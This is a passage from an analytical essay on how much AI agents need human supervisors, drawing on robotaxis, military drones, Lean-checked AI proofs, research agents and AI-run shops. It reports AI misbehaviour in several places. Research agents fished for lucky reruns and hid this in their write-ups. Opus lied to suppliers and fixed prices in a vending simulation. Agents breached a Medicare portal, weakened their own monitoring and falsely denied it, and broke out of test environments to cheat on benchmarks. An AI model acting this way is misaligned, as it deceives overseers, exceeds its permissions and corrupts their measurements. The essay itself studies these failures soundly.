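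Nusca also gives Waymo's latest safety figures. Over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company counts 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. These figures are compatible with the freeway ban, because a car can be very safe on average and still repeatedly mishandle roadworks in a way that a person watching would have corrected at once.

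### Tools and agents

People debated these drawbacks in general terms years before robotaxis were in service. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, which was warning that a powerful AI pursuing its own goal could destroy humanity. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which finds a good route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car. The driver can ask for a route without tolls or ignore the suggestion. Karnofsky argued that a far more intelligent tool could do the same for harder problems, with a person looking at every plan before it was carried out.

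In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen replied that agents will outcompete tools. Agents are faster because they don't have to wait for people. He also argued that they become more intelligent, because an agent can choose what data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. A tool that leaves those choices to a person will learn less from the same resources. This part of the argument would hold even if people could approve every step instantly.

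Most of the choices that make a machine more intelligent are about its own thinking, so a company can leave those to the machine and still have a person approve what it does to the outside world. A medical AI might choose which journals to read but need a doctor's permission to prescribe. This division is less clear when the AI has to act in order to learn, for example by trying a new dose on a patient to see what happens.

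In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, doubts that the market will push all the way towards agents and expects demand to settle on systems that are only agent-like enough to be useful. She accepts that agents save a person the work of turning an aim into a series of requests. But she argues that a system that will pursue an aim by any available route produces expensive surprises whenever its owner has described the aim badly. Employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules, she points out, to someone who advances the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw.

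She also argues that an agent competes with a person who has equally advanced tools, not a person working alone. If most of the intelligence is in the tools, there is little to gain from removing the person.

The example with 100 steps helps show when she is right. Approvals made that task take 31 times as long because each covered only two seconds of work. If an agent works for eight hours before anyone checks the result, a one-minute check adds only 0.2 percent to the time. Nobody can properly check eight hours of work in a minute, but even a full hour would add only 12.5 percent. Many businesses would accept that delay for a second opinion. In a dogfight or a fast-moving market, where the decisions that matter come seconds apart, a person with excellent tools will still lose to an agent that doesn't have to wait.

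Waymo's cars choose thousands of actions on every trip without a person's approval, but they also stop to request human help with situations such as a school bus. Karnofsky and Gwern both wrote as if a company had to choose between a machine that acts and one that a person controls, and these cars don't fit either description well.

### Will rivals drop their supervisors?

Competition could push companies to remove supervisors even where they do more good than harm. Suppose supervision adds $1 to the cost of a job and prevents one $50,000 accident in every 20,000 jobs. It saves $2.50 per job, so a company that pays for all its accidents will keep its supervisors, and a rival that gets rid of them will lose money. Now suppose the victims bear two thirds of the cost of each accident. Supervision then saves the company only 83 cents per job, so the company gains 17 cents per job by dropping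 it. Its rivals have to do the same or charge more, even if all their managers would rather keep the supervisors.

Robotaxi companies seem to have little financial incentive to remove their remote assistants. If Waymo's assistants cost $25 an hour, which is a guess, they came to less than 75 cents a ride in February. By removing them, the company would risk losing its permission to operate. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a competitor that General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. So far, competition has led companies to have each assistant cover more cars, but all seven companies in the Senate investigation still employ remote assistants.

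Armies have stronger reasons to remove humans from the controls. An army that hesitates may lose the battle, while civilians on the other side suffer much of the harm from its mistakes. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that once one side has swarms that attack without human approval, its opponents will feel compelled to automate their defences. It also warns that field commanders may come to see removing people as necessary before their superiors have authorised it.

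The United States is in a hurry to acquire more drones. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Weeks (2026), in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, quotes him promising the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history". Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

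The memo discusses cheap drones in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do, but it doesn't propose dropping human approval of strikes. Large numbers of drones do strain supervisors, but perhaps less than people assume. If 1,000 drones each need a one-minute approval within the same ten minutes, the army needs 100 people to give them, which is a lot but far fewer than 1,000 pilots. Losing the radio link, or having only three seconds to decide, is a much stronger reason to leave people out.

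American policy wouldn't necessarily prevent the military from using weapons without a human at the controls. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Pentagon's directive has never required a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the directive as a Pentagon official, says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he isn't very worried about its revision because he trusts the military to put reliability first. He has a point, since no commander wants a weapon that might attack his own side. But this protects people only from failures that the commander cares about. He may consider a drone reliable if it hits every enemy soldier, even if it occasionally hits a farmer too. Horowitz himself would like Congress to write the human role into law.

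The companies that make the software can also refuse to supply it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions, and it now wants its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. One company's refusal has little effect if a competitor is willing to sign.

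A restraint works better when it binds all the rivals at once, because then nobody falls behind by slowing down. Small Wars Journal compares a war between autonomous swarms to a "flash crash", a problem for which financial markets have found a partial remedy. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. During the fall, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares. No trading firm would have paused by itself, because the others would have profited at its expense. The exchange could stop them all because they were all trading on its computers, but nobody has that kind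 of control over two opposing armies.

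## How well do AI agents work with nobody supervising them?

An agent without a supervisor has nobody to catch its mistakes, and on a long task one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this, in which an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If h is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

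2^(−t/h)

An agent that completes half of its eight-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its 16-hour tasks. For 99 percent reliability, its owner could give it only tasks of about seven minutes or less.

Ord's model roughly fitted results from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Agents have improved a lot since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, adds that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

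The model assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake. If a reliable check shows that the agent has failed, it can try again, so its mistakes delay the result instead of ruining it. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 44 independent attempts. Without a check, it hands over a wrong answer nine times out of ten. So a long task whose result is easy to check may be safer to leave to an agent than a short one whose result nobody can judge.

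### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics suits unsupervised agents because a computer can check a proof. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the author writes out every step in a formal language. A small core program then confirms that each step follows from the accepted axioms or from something already proved, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds.

If an author gets each step right 99 percent of the time, a proof with 300 steps has a 5 percent chance of containing no mistakes. If Lean checks every step and the author redoes the ones it rejects, the proof takes about 303 attempts at a step instead of 300.

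In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced an AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since the late 2000s. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the mathematics with the formula 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, in which each x is a switch set to 0 or 1 and the total always stays between 0 and 1. Flipping x₄ changes the total by 0.5, and flipping x₃ changes it by 0.1. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that every formula of this kind has at least one fairly influential switch, however many switches there are. The guaranteed influence depends only on how much the total varies and on the largest number of switches multiplied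 together in one term.

PSI's research system, which used copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. PSI then gave the system related problems, and it improved the result twice while working on them.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he hasn't yet understood the proof but believes it because it has a Lean certificate and experts have already gone through the argument. He also recalls an attempted solution he blogged about in 2019 that turned out to be wrong.

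Lean did one part of a supervisor's job, which was to approve or reject each step. Having a mathematician approve every step as well would have delayed the proof without making it more reliable. People still chose the problem, and somebody had to confirm that the statement in Lean matched the conjecture. The two can differ because Lean has some surprising conventions. For whole numbers starting at zero, it treats 3 − 5 as 0, and it normally treats a number divided by zero as zero. An author who forgets this can state a theorem that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. But checking a statement of a page or less is far less work than checking a long proof.

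Language models used to be bad at long proofs. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard thought they couldn't yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because they tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding filler. Three months later OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on one day, some with certificates from Lean, a proof checker that rejects such filler.

### Correct but unreadable

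One of those results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the solutions to hard problems. The proof has a Lean certificate, but hardly anyone understood it when OpenAI released it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the central construction "alien craziness", the citations often irrelevant, and the paper impossible to read without an AI's help.

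The operation fully settled whether the conjecture is true, but people still had to do most of the work of giving mathematicians ideas they can use. Four Stanford and MIT researchers have written a guide to PSI's proof for other experts, and Lean can't write or check that kind of explanation.

A new algorithm for minimum spanning trees shows the same division of work. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect a set of points, such as towns that need a cable network. Since the 1990s computer scientists have been able to check whether a given tree is the cheapest in linear time, which means time proportional to the number of possible links. Finding the tree that fast required random choices until November 2026, when Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that needs none. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that they wrote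 that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

These three were full supervisors, because they checked the machine's work before anyone relied on it. Other researchers are already building on recent results of this kind. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which addresses a related problem, cited their paper within days. It was also produced with help from OpenAI's models, and its shortest-path results were released with Lean files. Such files become more valuable as papers appear faster, since an undetected mistake would spread to everything that depends on it.

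Experts have begun to rely on computer checks of proofs before reading the proofs themselves. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a theorem in quantum information that OpenAI has now proved in full. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that he presumes the new proof is correct and mentions that it reportedly has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. He had given GPT-5.5 the same problem a month earlier, and it didn't make much progress.

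### Research without an answer key

Most research can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

When an agent makes many attempts and checks them with an imperfect test, most of the results that pass can be failures. For example, an agent might have one good idea in a hundred and use a test that passes every good idea but also one bad idea in twenty. Out of 10,000 ideas, 100 good ones and 495 bad ones would pass, so about five sixths of what the agent presents as successes would be failures. A faster agent would produce more of these failures without reducing their share.

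Something similar happened when the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better technique for improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Human researchers had recently found one that neither AI had seen, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and write up the results.

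OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, after Epoch allowed for the fact that Sol's method slowed training down. A more generous assessment that ignored the slowdown would give it 35 percent. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying older methods. The technique that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came up with didn't improve performance.

The agents' write-ups made their results look better than they were. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If a method's score typically varies by one point between runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its average. Both agents recognised the problem in their notes. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well). Its write-up mentioned these reruns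 only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns at all.

Epoch could catch some of this automatically by having a separate program rerun each final method several times, somewhere the agent can't interfere, and counting only the average of those runs. Automatically checking whether an idea is new is harder. Both write-ups barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on, and Owen and Bye had to read the agents' reasoning to discover this.

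Newer models did better but still didn't match SDPO, although they had probably seen the paper on it in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. Both agents knew of an idea that worked, so they had trouble with more than inventing one.

SDPO is a demanding benchmark because it is a published success, and nobody counts the human projects that used as much computing and led nowhere. Epoch didn't give other people the same task and budget, so the study can't show how an ordinary researcher would have compared. The study covers only one technique. It also didn't include a run in which a person checked on the agent once a day and told it to stop chasing lucky scores, which would have directly measured the value of a supervisor.

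### Two rejected papers

A second study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave agents more open questions. The researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down the main question each paper addressed, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the same questions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

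The reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents abandoned these after testing them on poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both agents left more than half of their budget for calling AI models unspent, although they could see the balance and had instructions to use it.

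The agents also had a tool for reviewing their own drafts, which found many of the faults that human reviewers later raised, but they mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. So a supervisor who only pointed out the faults might have achieved little. The agents needed someone to tell them that their whole approach was failing and that they still had time and money to try another.

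The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and after working on the same question for months, they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped lead the study, are known for doubting that AI research will soon be fully automated, and the team discloses this as a possible bias. Team members disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their first conclusions. A reader pointed out that some of these failures may come from the software around a model, which decides when the model plans, asks for reviews and stops. If so, better software could fix them without a more intelligent model.

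More ordinary work also produces results that are hard to score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that Epoch had tested six models on tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

AI companies have the most experience of combining agents with human researchers. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, though AI had automated some parts of the work with people still involved. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

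This figure covers more than supervision, though people often quote figures like it to show that agents need supervisors. Someone who tells an agent which feature to build sets its goal, and someone who writes a difficult function does part of the work. The figure also measures how often people took part, not how much worse the code would have been without them. Still, the company can gain only so much from the other 12 percent of changes. If those changes used to take an average amount of human time, handing them over entirely frees 12 percent of the time people spent on all changes, enough for about 14 percent more changes. Any larger gain has to come from making people faster at the changes they still work on.

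The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic a month later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress. Both accounts may be right if AI speeds up some parts of the work but the slower parts still limit the overall pace. However, the safety report is based on an assessment, while Kavukcuoglu was discussing his own company's products in an interview.

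### Shops run by AI

A business is easier to score than a research paper because it makes or loses money. But the profit or loss is only known late, and an agent can increase profit in ways the owner wouldn't approve of.

In early 2025 Anthropic let Claudius, an agent running on the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model, manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

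The shop run by Claudius, an AI agent, started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Claudius bought metal cubes as a novelty and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for about $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25 percent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and around 1 April it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie.

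The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and expanded to New York and London. Claudius mostly stopped having money-losing weeks. Besides better models, it had software that showed what each item had cost, a customer database and a better web browser. Anthropic also required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. Its quotes became higher and the promised waits longer, but both were more realistic. Giving Claudius a second agent as its manager helped less.

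Much of the improvement therefore came from ordinary business practices that would also have helped an inexperienced human shopkeeper. None of these practices required a person to approve each sale. But people still had to help the agents out of awkward situations. Claudius was willing to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for future delivery, until someone pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. It also offered a customer a job as a security guard at less than California's minimum wage.

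Customers who were trying to cheat did more damage. *The Wall Street Journal* had a machine in its newsroom, where reporters persuaded the agent to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation it had bought for them. A forged document helped convince the agent that the company's board had approved the giveaways, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Anthropic's staff had been easier customers, but they also enjoyed testing Claudius, so neither office is a good guide to how the agent would do in a shop where most people just want to buy a drink.

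Andon Labs has since let agents run businesses open to the public. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco, where an agent hired the staff, and a café in Stockholm, where an agent based on Google's Gemini does the ordering. The Associated Press reported in May that the café had made about $5,700 in sales in its first weeks and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the spending was on setup, so these figures don't yet show that the business has failed. The agent's mistakes are better evidence of how well it works. It ordered 6,000 napkins, bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and sometimes missed the bakery's deadline, which left the baristas without bread for sandwiches.

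Agents make far more money in simulations. Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and a year to run an imaginary vending-machine business. In late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Opus promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, lied to suppliers about what their competitors charged, and, in a version of the test with several businesses, agreed on prices with rival agents.

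Opus may have behaved this way partly because it suspected that the customers weren't real. Even so, it made some of its money through fraud, and an owner who looked only at the profits would have missed this and preferred Opus to Claudius, which lost money through incompetence.

### Reaching the goal the wrong way

Some agents have caused trouble outside simulations. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In one, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The technology magazine Information Age reports that the breach happened in June and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

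In October, ABC News reported two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. A person on the loop can step in only if she can see what the system is doing, and these agents were reducing what she could see.

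Nineteen cases are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. OpenAI's agents do a huge number of tasks, so the rate may be tiny, but the company can publish only the cases it notices.

Some of these operations defeat their own purpose. Aaronson writes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that AIs have been breaking out of test environments and into servers, so far only to cheat on benchmarks. A benchmark is supposed to measure what a model can do, so an agent that steals the answers meets the stated goal of a higher score but makes the measurement worthless.

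The Medicare breach is a harder case. Unwanted harm counts against effectiveness, but if the direct effects really were minor, they might not outweigh a valuable result. A manager who counted only time, money and direct damage could call the operation effective. Most of the people whose records the portal serves would still object, as they would to a burglar who looked through their drawers and took nothing, because nobody had permission. That is a question of legitimacy, and an agent can't make up for the lack of permission by doing its task well.

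The manager's calculation may also be wrong. OpenAI lost some of the Australian government's trust because of the breach, and officials had to spend time finding out what had happened. These consequences came months after the agent had finished, and some fell on people who had never asked for its help. A company that scores its agents at the end of each task will miss them.

### Which failures will better models fix?

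Giving a more capable agent the same instructions would help to separate failures of ability from failures caused by incomplete instructions, because failures of ability should become less common. Claudius nearly stopped selling below cost with newer models and better records, and the café's 6,000 napkins also look like a failure of ability. So does abandoning a good research idea after one poor test, though nobody has yet shown that newer agents avoid it. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also ignored explicit limits on the length of their papers, which incomplete instructions can't explain.

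When the instructions leave something out, a more capable agent may do more damage, because it finds more ways to meet the goal as written. Opus's owner wanted profits from honest trading but asked only for profits. Epoch's agents were supposed to find a useful technique, but they worked on raising the score used as a proxy for one. Greater skill would have helped them find a real improvement, but also make a false one look convincing.

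Longer instructions would prevent some of this. Andon Labs could forbid lying to customers and fixing prices, but it would also have to anticipate tax evasion, fake reviews and whatever else a clever agent might try. Human employees don't need the whole list because they already know most of it. In a sense the models do too, but knowing doesn't always change what they do. Fable 5 wrote in its own notes that its reruns were a way of fishing for lucky scores, and it kept doing them.

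Some failures are hard to place confidently in either group. Claudius's generosity cost it money, but Anthropic suspected that the generosity came from training the model to be helpful. If so, better arithmetic alone wouldn't fix it. OpenAI can't explain why its agents weakened their own monitoring, so outsiders can't tell whether clearer instructions would have stopped them.

A theorem stated in Lean comes closer than any of these tasks to a fully specified goal, because the statement defines exactly what a correct proof must establish. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture fully met that goal, but Moshkovitz couldn't read it because the Lean statement didn't require a proof that people could follow.

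## Do machines lack judgement and wisdom?

When an agent follows its instructions exactly and does something its owner would hate, people usually complain that it lacks judgement. Many writers on war conclude that a person has to stay at the controls to supply that judgement. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay have made the most careful version of this argument, and they define judgement narrowly enough to test.

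### Bread and butter

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They use "judgement" to mean specifying payoffs, or how good or bad each possible result would be. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives an example. An AI can use past weather to predict whether it will rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet outweighs the bother of carrying an umbrella.

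The next steps in the argument come from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people eat more of it and want more butter. Similarly, as AI makes prediction cheaper, organisations will make more predictions, and somebody has to judge what the possible outcomes of each one are worth. Human judgement therefore becomes more valuable.

An earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), applies this to particular military jobs. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to take over much of logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. People keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are poor and goals are disputed. Planning and intelligence need both people and machines, because data are plentiful but the judgements are difficult. Automation is risky when the goal is clear but the data are poor, as when a weapon is set to destroy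 a certain kind of truck but has only a blurred picture of the road. They also expect a clever enemy to change the problem as soon as AI gets good at solving it.

The butter analogy doesn't show that judgement has to come from humans. Cheap bread increases the demand for butter whether a person or a machine churns it, and a high price for butter is a good reason to build a churning machine. Georgia Tech quotes Lindsay himself as saying that armies have automated action, then data collection and now prediction, and as asking when they will automate judgement, or whether parts of it can't be automated.

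In an economics working paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that better prediction makes judgement more valuable only "as long as judgment is not too difficult". They treat judgement as the effort of working out what each outcome would be worth. An officer who can't work out how bad each outcome would be gains little from a better forecast of which one is coming. This complicates the military argument, because Goldfarb and Lindsay stress how hard judgement is in war.

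### Judging in advance

Even if only people can specify payoffs, they don't have to do it while the machine is working. A woman who minds getting soaked five times as much as she minds carrying an umbrella should take it whenever the chance of rain is above one in five. She can enter that threshold in her phone once, and for years the phone can apply her judgement to each morning's forecast and remind her when to take the umbrella, without further input from her.

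Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that if someone can state in advance exactly when to take each action, one act of judgement can cover many cases, and an organisation can automate the rest. Armies already work partly in this way. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires them to treat a person as a civilian if there is any doubt, so soldiers today apply a judgement that diplomats made decades ago.

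Exceptions make it hard to specify judgement in advance. A woman deciding whether to carry an umbrella will want it at a lower chance of rain if she is wearing suede shoes or going to a funeral. Ten yes-or-no details like these produce 1,024 situations, and nobody will fill in a table that long. Goldfarb and Lindsay give the example of diabetes, where the best treatment depends so much on the patient that a developer can't feasibly settle it beforehand. They conclude that in such cases the AI should show its prediction to a person, who then decides.

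A supervisor can help with an exception only if she notices it in time and knows better than the machine what the people in charge would want. That isn't guaranteed. A corporal who approves a drone strike is guessing what her commanders would say, and they are guessing what the government would say. Goldfarb and Lindsay want her to assess the data behind each prediction, weigh the local politics and reprogram the system when something unforeseen happens. An army may not have many corporals who can do all of that.

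### Can a machine work out what people want?

A person's wants are facts about that person, so a machine may be able to predict them. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of text in which people praise, complain and regret. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. In a later study, Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral and thoughtful than that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column.

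These results show that models can predict well what people approve of on average. They are weaker evidence about hard cases, because a model can get a high correlation by rating rescuing a stranger above robbing one. Averages also hide the differences between people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China, and found that the models could not account for players' backgrounds and personal preferences. Those models are now old, and an assistant that has read ten years of its owner's emails would have much more information about that person.

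A machine that can't infer a payoff can also send a person a question about it, as Waymo's cars do when a road is confusing. Someone who answers an occasional question supplies judgement during the operation but does much less than a supervisor who approves every action.

### The figure in the window

Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader who gave permission to fire on the wrong place, uses a broader idea of judgement. He writes that a figure in an upstairs window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. Others, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, think more data and computing power will let machines tell the difference, but Ramos disagrees.

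In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, however, Ramos's example is mostly a prediction. The soldier doesn't know what the figure is doing, so she fills in that missing fact from posture, the time of day and whether there is a washing line. She uses judgement when she decides how large a risk of killing a civilian to accept. Ramos uses one word for both, but claims about each need different evidence. Machines have been getting much better at filling in missing facts. Researchers could test whether machines can interpret a figure in a window as well as a soldier does by showing both the same footage of people whose intentions later became clear.

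The soldier might outperform the software, because she may have walked down that street yesterday and an enemy disguised as a civilian will try to exploit whatever the software relies on. But the claim that AI "computes" doesn't settle whether she would, because it describes how a machine reaches an answer, not how good the answer is. The Delft racing drone beat three champions even though it also processes pixels and doesn't see a gate as a pilot does.

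The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with an idealized soldier, who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Ramos's platoon is a good counterexample. His men had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet under fire, and even with air support and elite troops he chose wrongly. An army deciding whether to automate needs to know how well exhausted soldiers perform, since the machine would replace them.

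### Generals and explanations

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that more data and computing power will not make AI very useful in command. Machine learning relies on induction, or generalising from past cases. A program that has seen a thousand armoured columns might learn that columns with fuel trucks usually attack within two days. Hunter and Bowen say that command needs abduction, which means guessing the explanation that best accounts for the facts, and that induction cannot replace it. For example, a general who notices that a column's fuel trucks are riding high on their springs may guess that they are empty and that the enemy is bluffing.

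This may fairly describe how engineers train AI, but it doesn't determine what the trained system can do. Medical diagnosis is a standard example of abduction, since a doctor looks for the disease that would best explain the symptoms. MAI-DxO did this much better than the doctors in Microsoft's study. The general may have a harder problem, because patients rarely fake their symptoms to mislead a doctor, but he and the doctor use the same kind of reasoning. Hunter and Bowen limit their claim to "narrow" AI and write that general AI exists only in science fiction, which was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now.

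The biggest obstacle that *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* identifies is undecidability. A problem is undecidable if no step-by-step procedure can solve every case of it. Mathematicians have shown that even the card game Magic: The Gathering contains such problems, so a war may well contain them too. But generals can't solve undecidable problems either. They make a reasonable guess and revise it, and the mathematics doesn't prevent a machine from doing the same.

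James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, makes a related argument in an article for CSIS. He points out that nobody has data from a war between nuclear powers, so an AI would have to learn from simulations of how an enemy might react. But human leaders have no experience of such a war either, so this is a weak reason to rely on them instead. Johnson is more persuasive when he lists questions that data could not answer, such as which national interests are worth soldiers' lives. These are questions about payoffs, in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. A government should answer them, but it can answer many of them before a crisis starts.

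### Reckoning

In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a summary of a talk on the theme of his 2019 book, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls what computers do "reckoning", a kind of calculation at which they excel. Judgement, for him, is deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. He expected reckoning systems to change the world but saw nothing in AI "as currently conceived" that came close to judgement. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, a review of the book in Philosophy Now, explains that he did not think more computing power would help, because he thought the barrier was how algorithms engage with the world.

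*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes at length Smith's example of a computer copying a file to a USB stick. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick because it can't distinguish the one its user meant from whatever is in the drive. The program could be improved to check the stick's serial number, but a more skilled trickster could forge it.

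A person can fall for the same trick. But according to Smith, a person, unlike the machine, cares about the stick itself and knows that she must give up her idea of what is in the drive if it turns out to be false. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov showed this kind of judgement in 1983, when he disbelieved a computer's report of incoming American missiles.

Smith's distinction identifies a real weakness in today's agents. Agents that cheat on benchmarks, for example, treat the score as if it were the ability. Schools that teach to the test do the same, though, so people don't always have judgement in this sense either. It is also unclear how anyone would detect it. Keer admires Smith's work but can't tell how much of his account describes a specific mechanism and how much is a placeholder for a future theory. A machine that reliably noticed and corrected errors in its picture of the world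 would operate as well as one that really cared.

### What wisdom would look like

Psychologists have tried to define wisdom in a way that could apply to machines. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problems that people need wisdom for. Nobody can solve these problems by calculation, for instance because the values at stake don't fit on one scale or because the situation is unlike anything the person has met before.

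People handle such problems with rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case", and with stories about how events might unfold. These often conflict, so people also need metacognition, the monitoring and managing of their own thinking. Johnson and colleagues think this is what AI most lacks. It includes knowing what one doesn't know, deferring to others who know more, imagining several ways things could turn out, and balancing different people's interests. In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history.

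A machine that was wise in this sense would need less supervision, since it would flag the cases where it needed help. Current models are unreliable at this, as GPT-5-mini's confident mistakes showed. But the people who might supervise them have the same fault. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national-security officials, found that their intuitions were "overwhelmingly overconfident".

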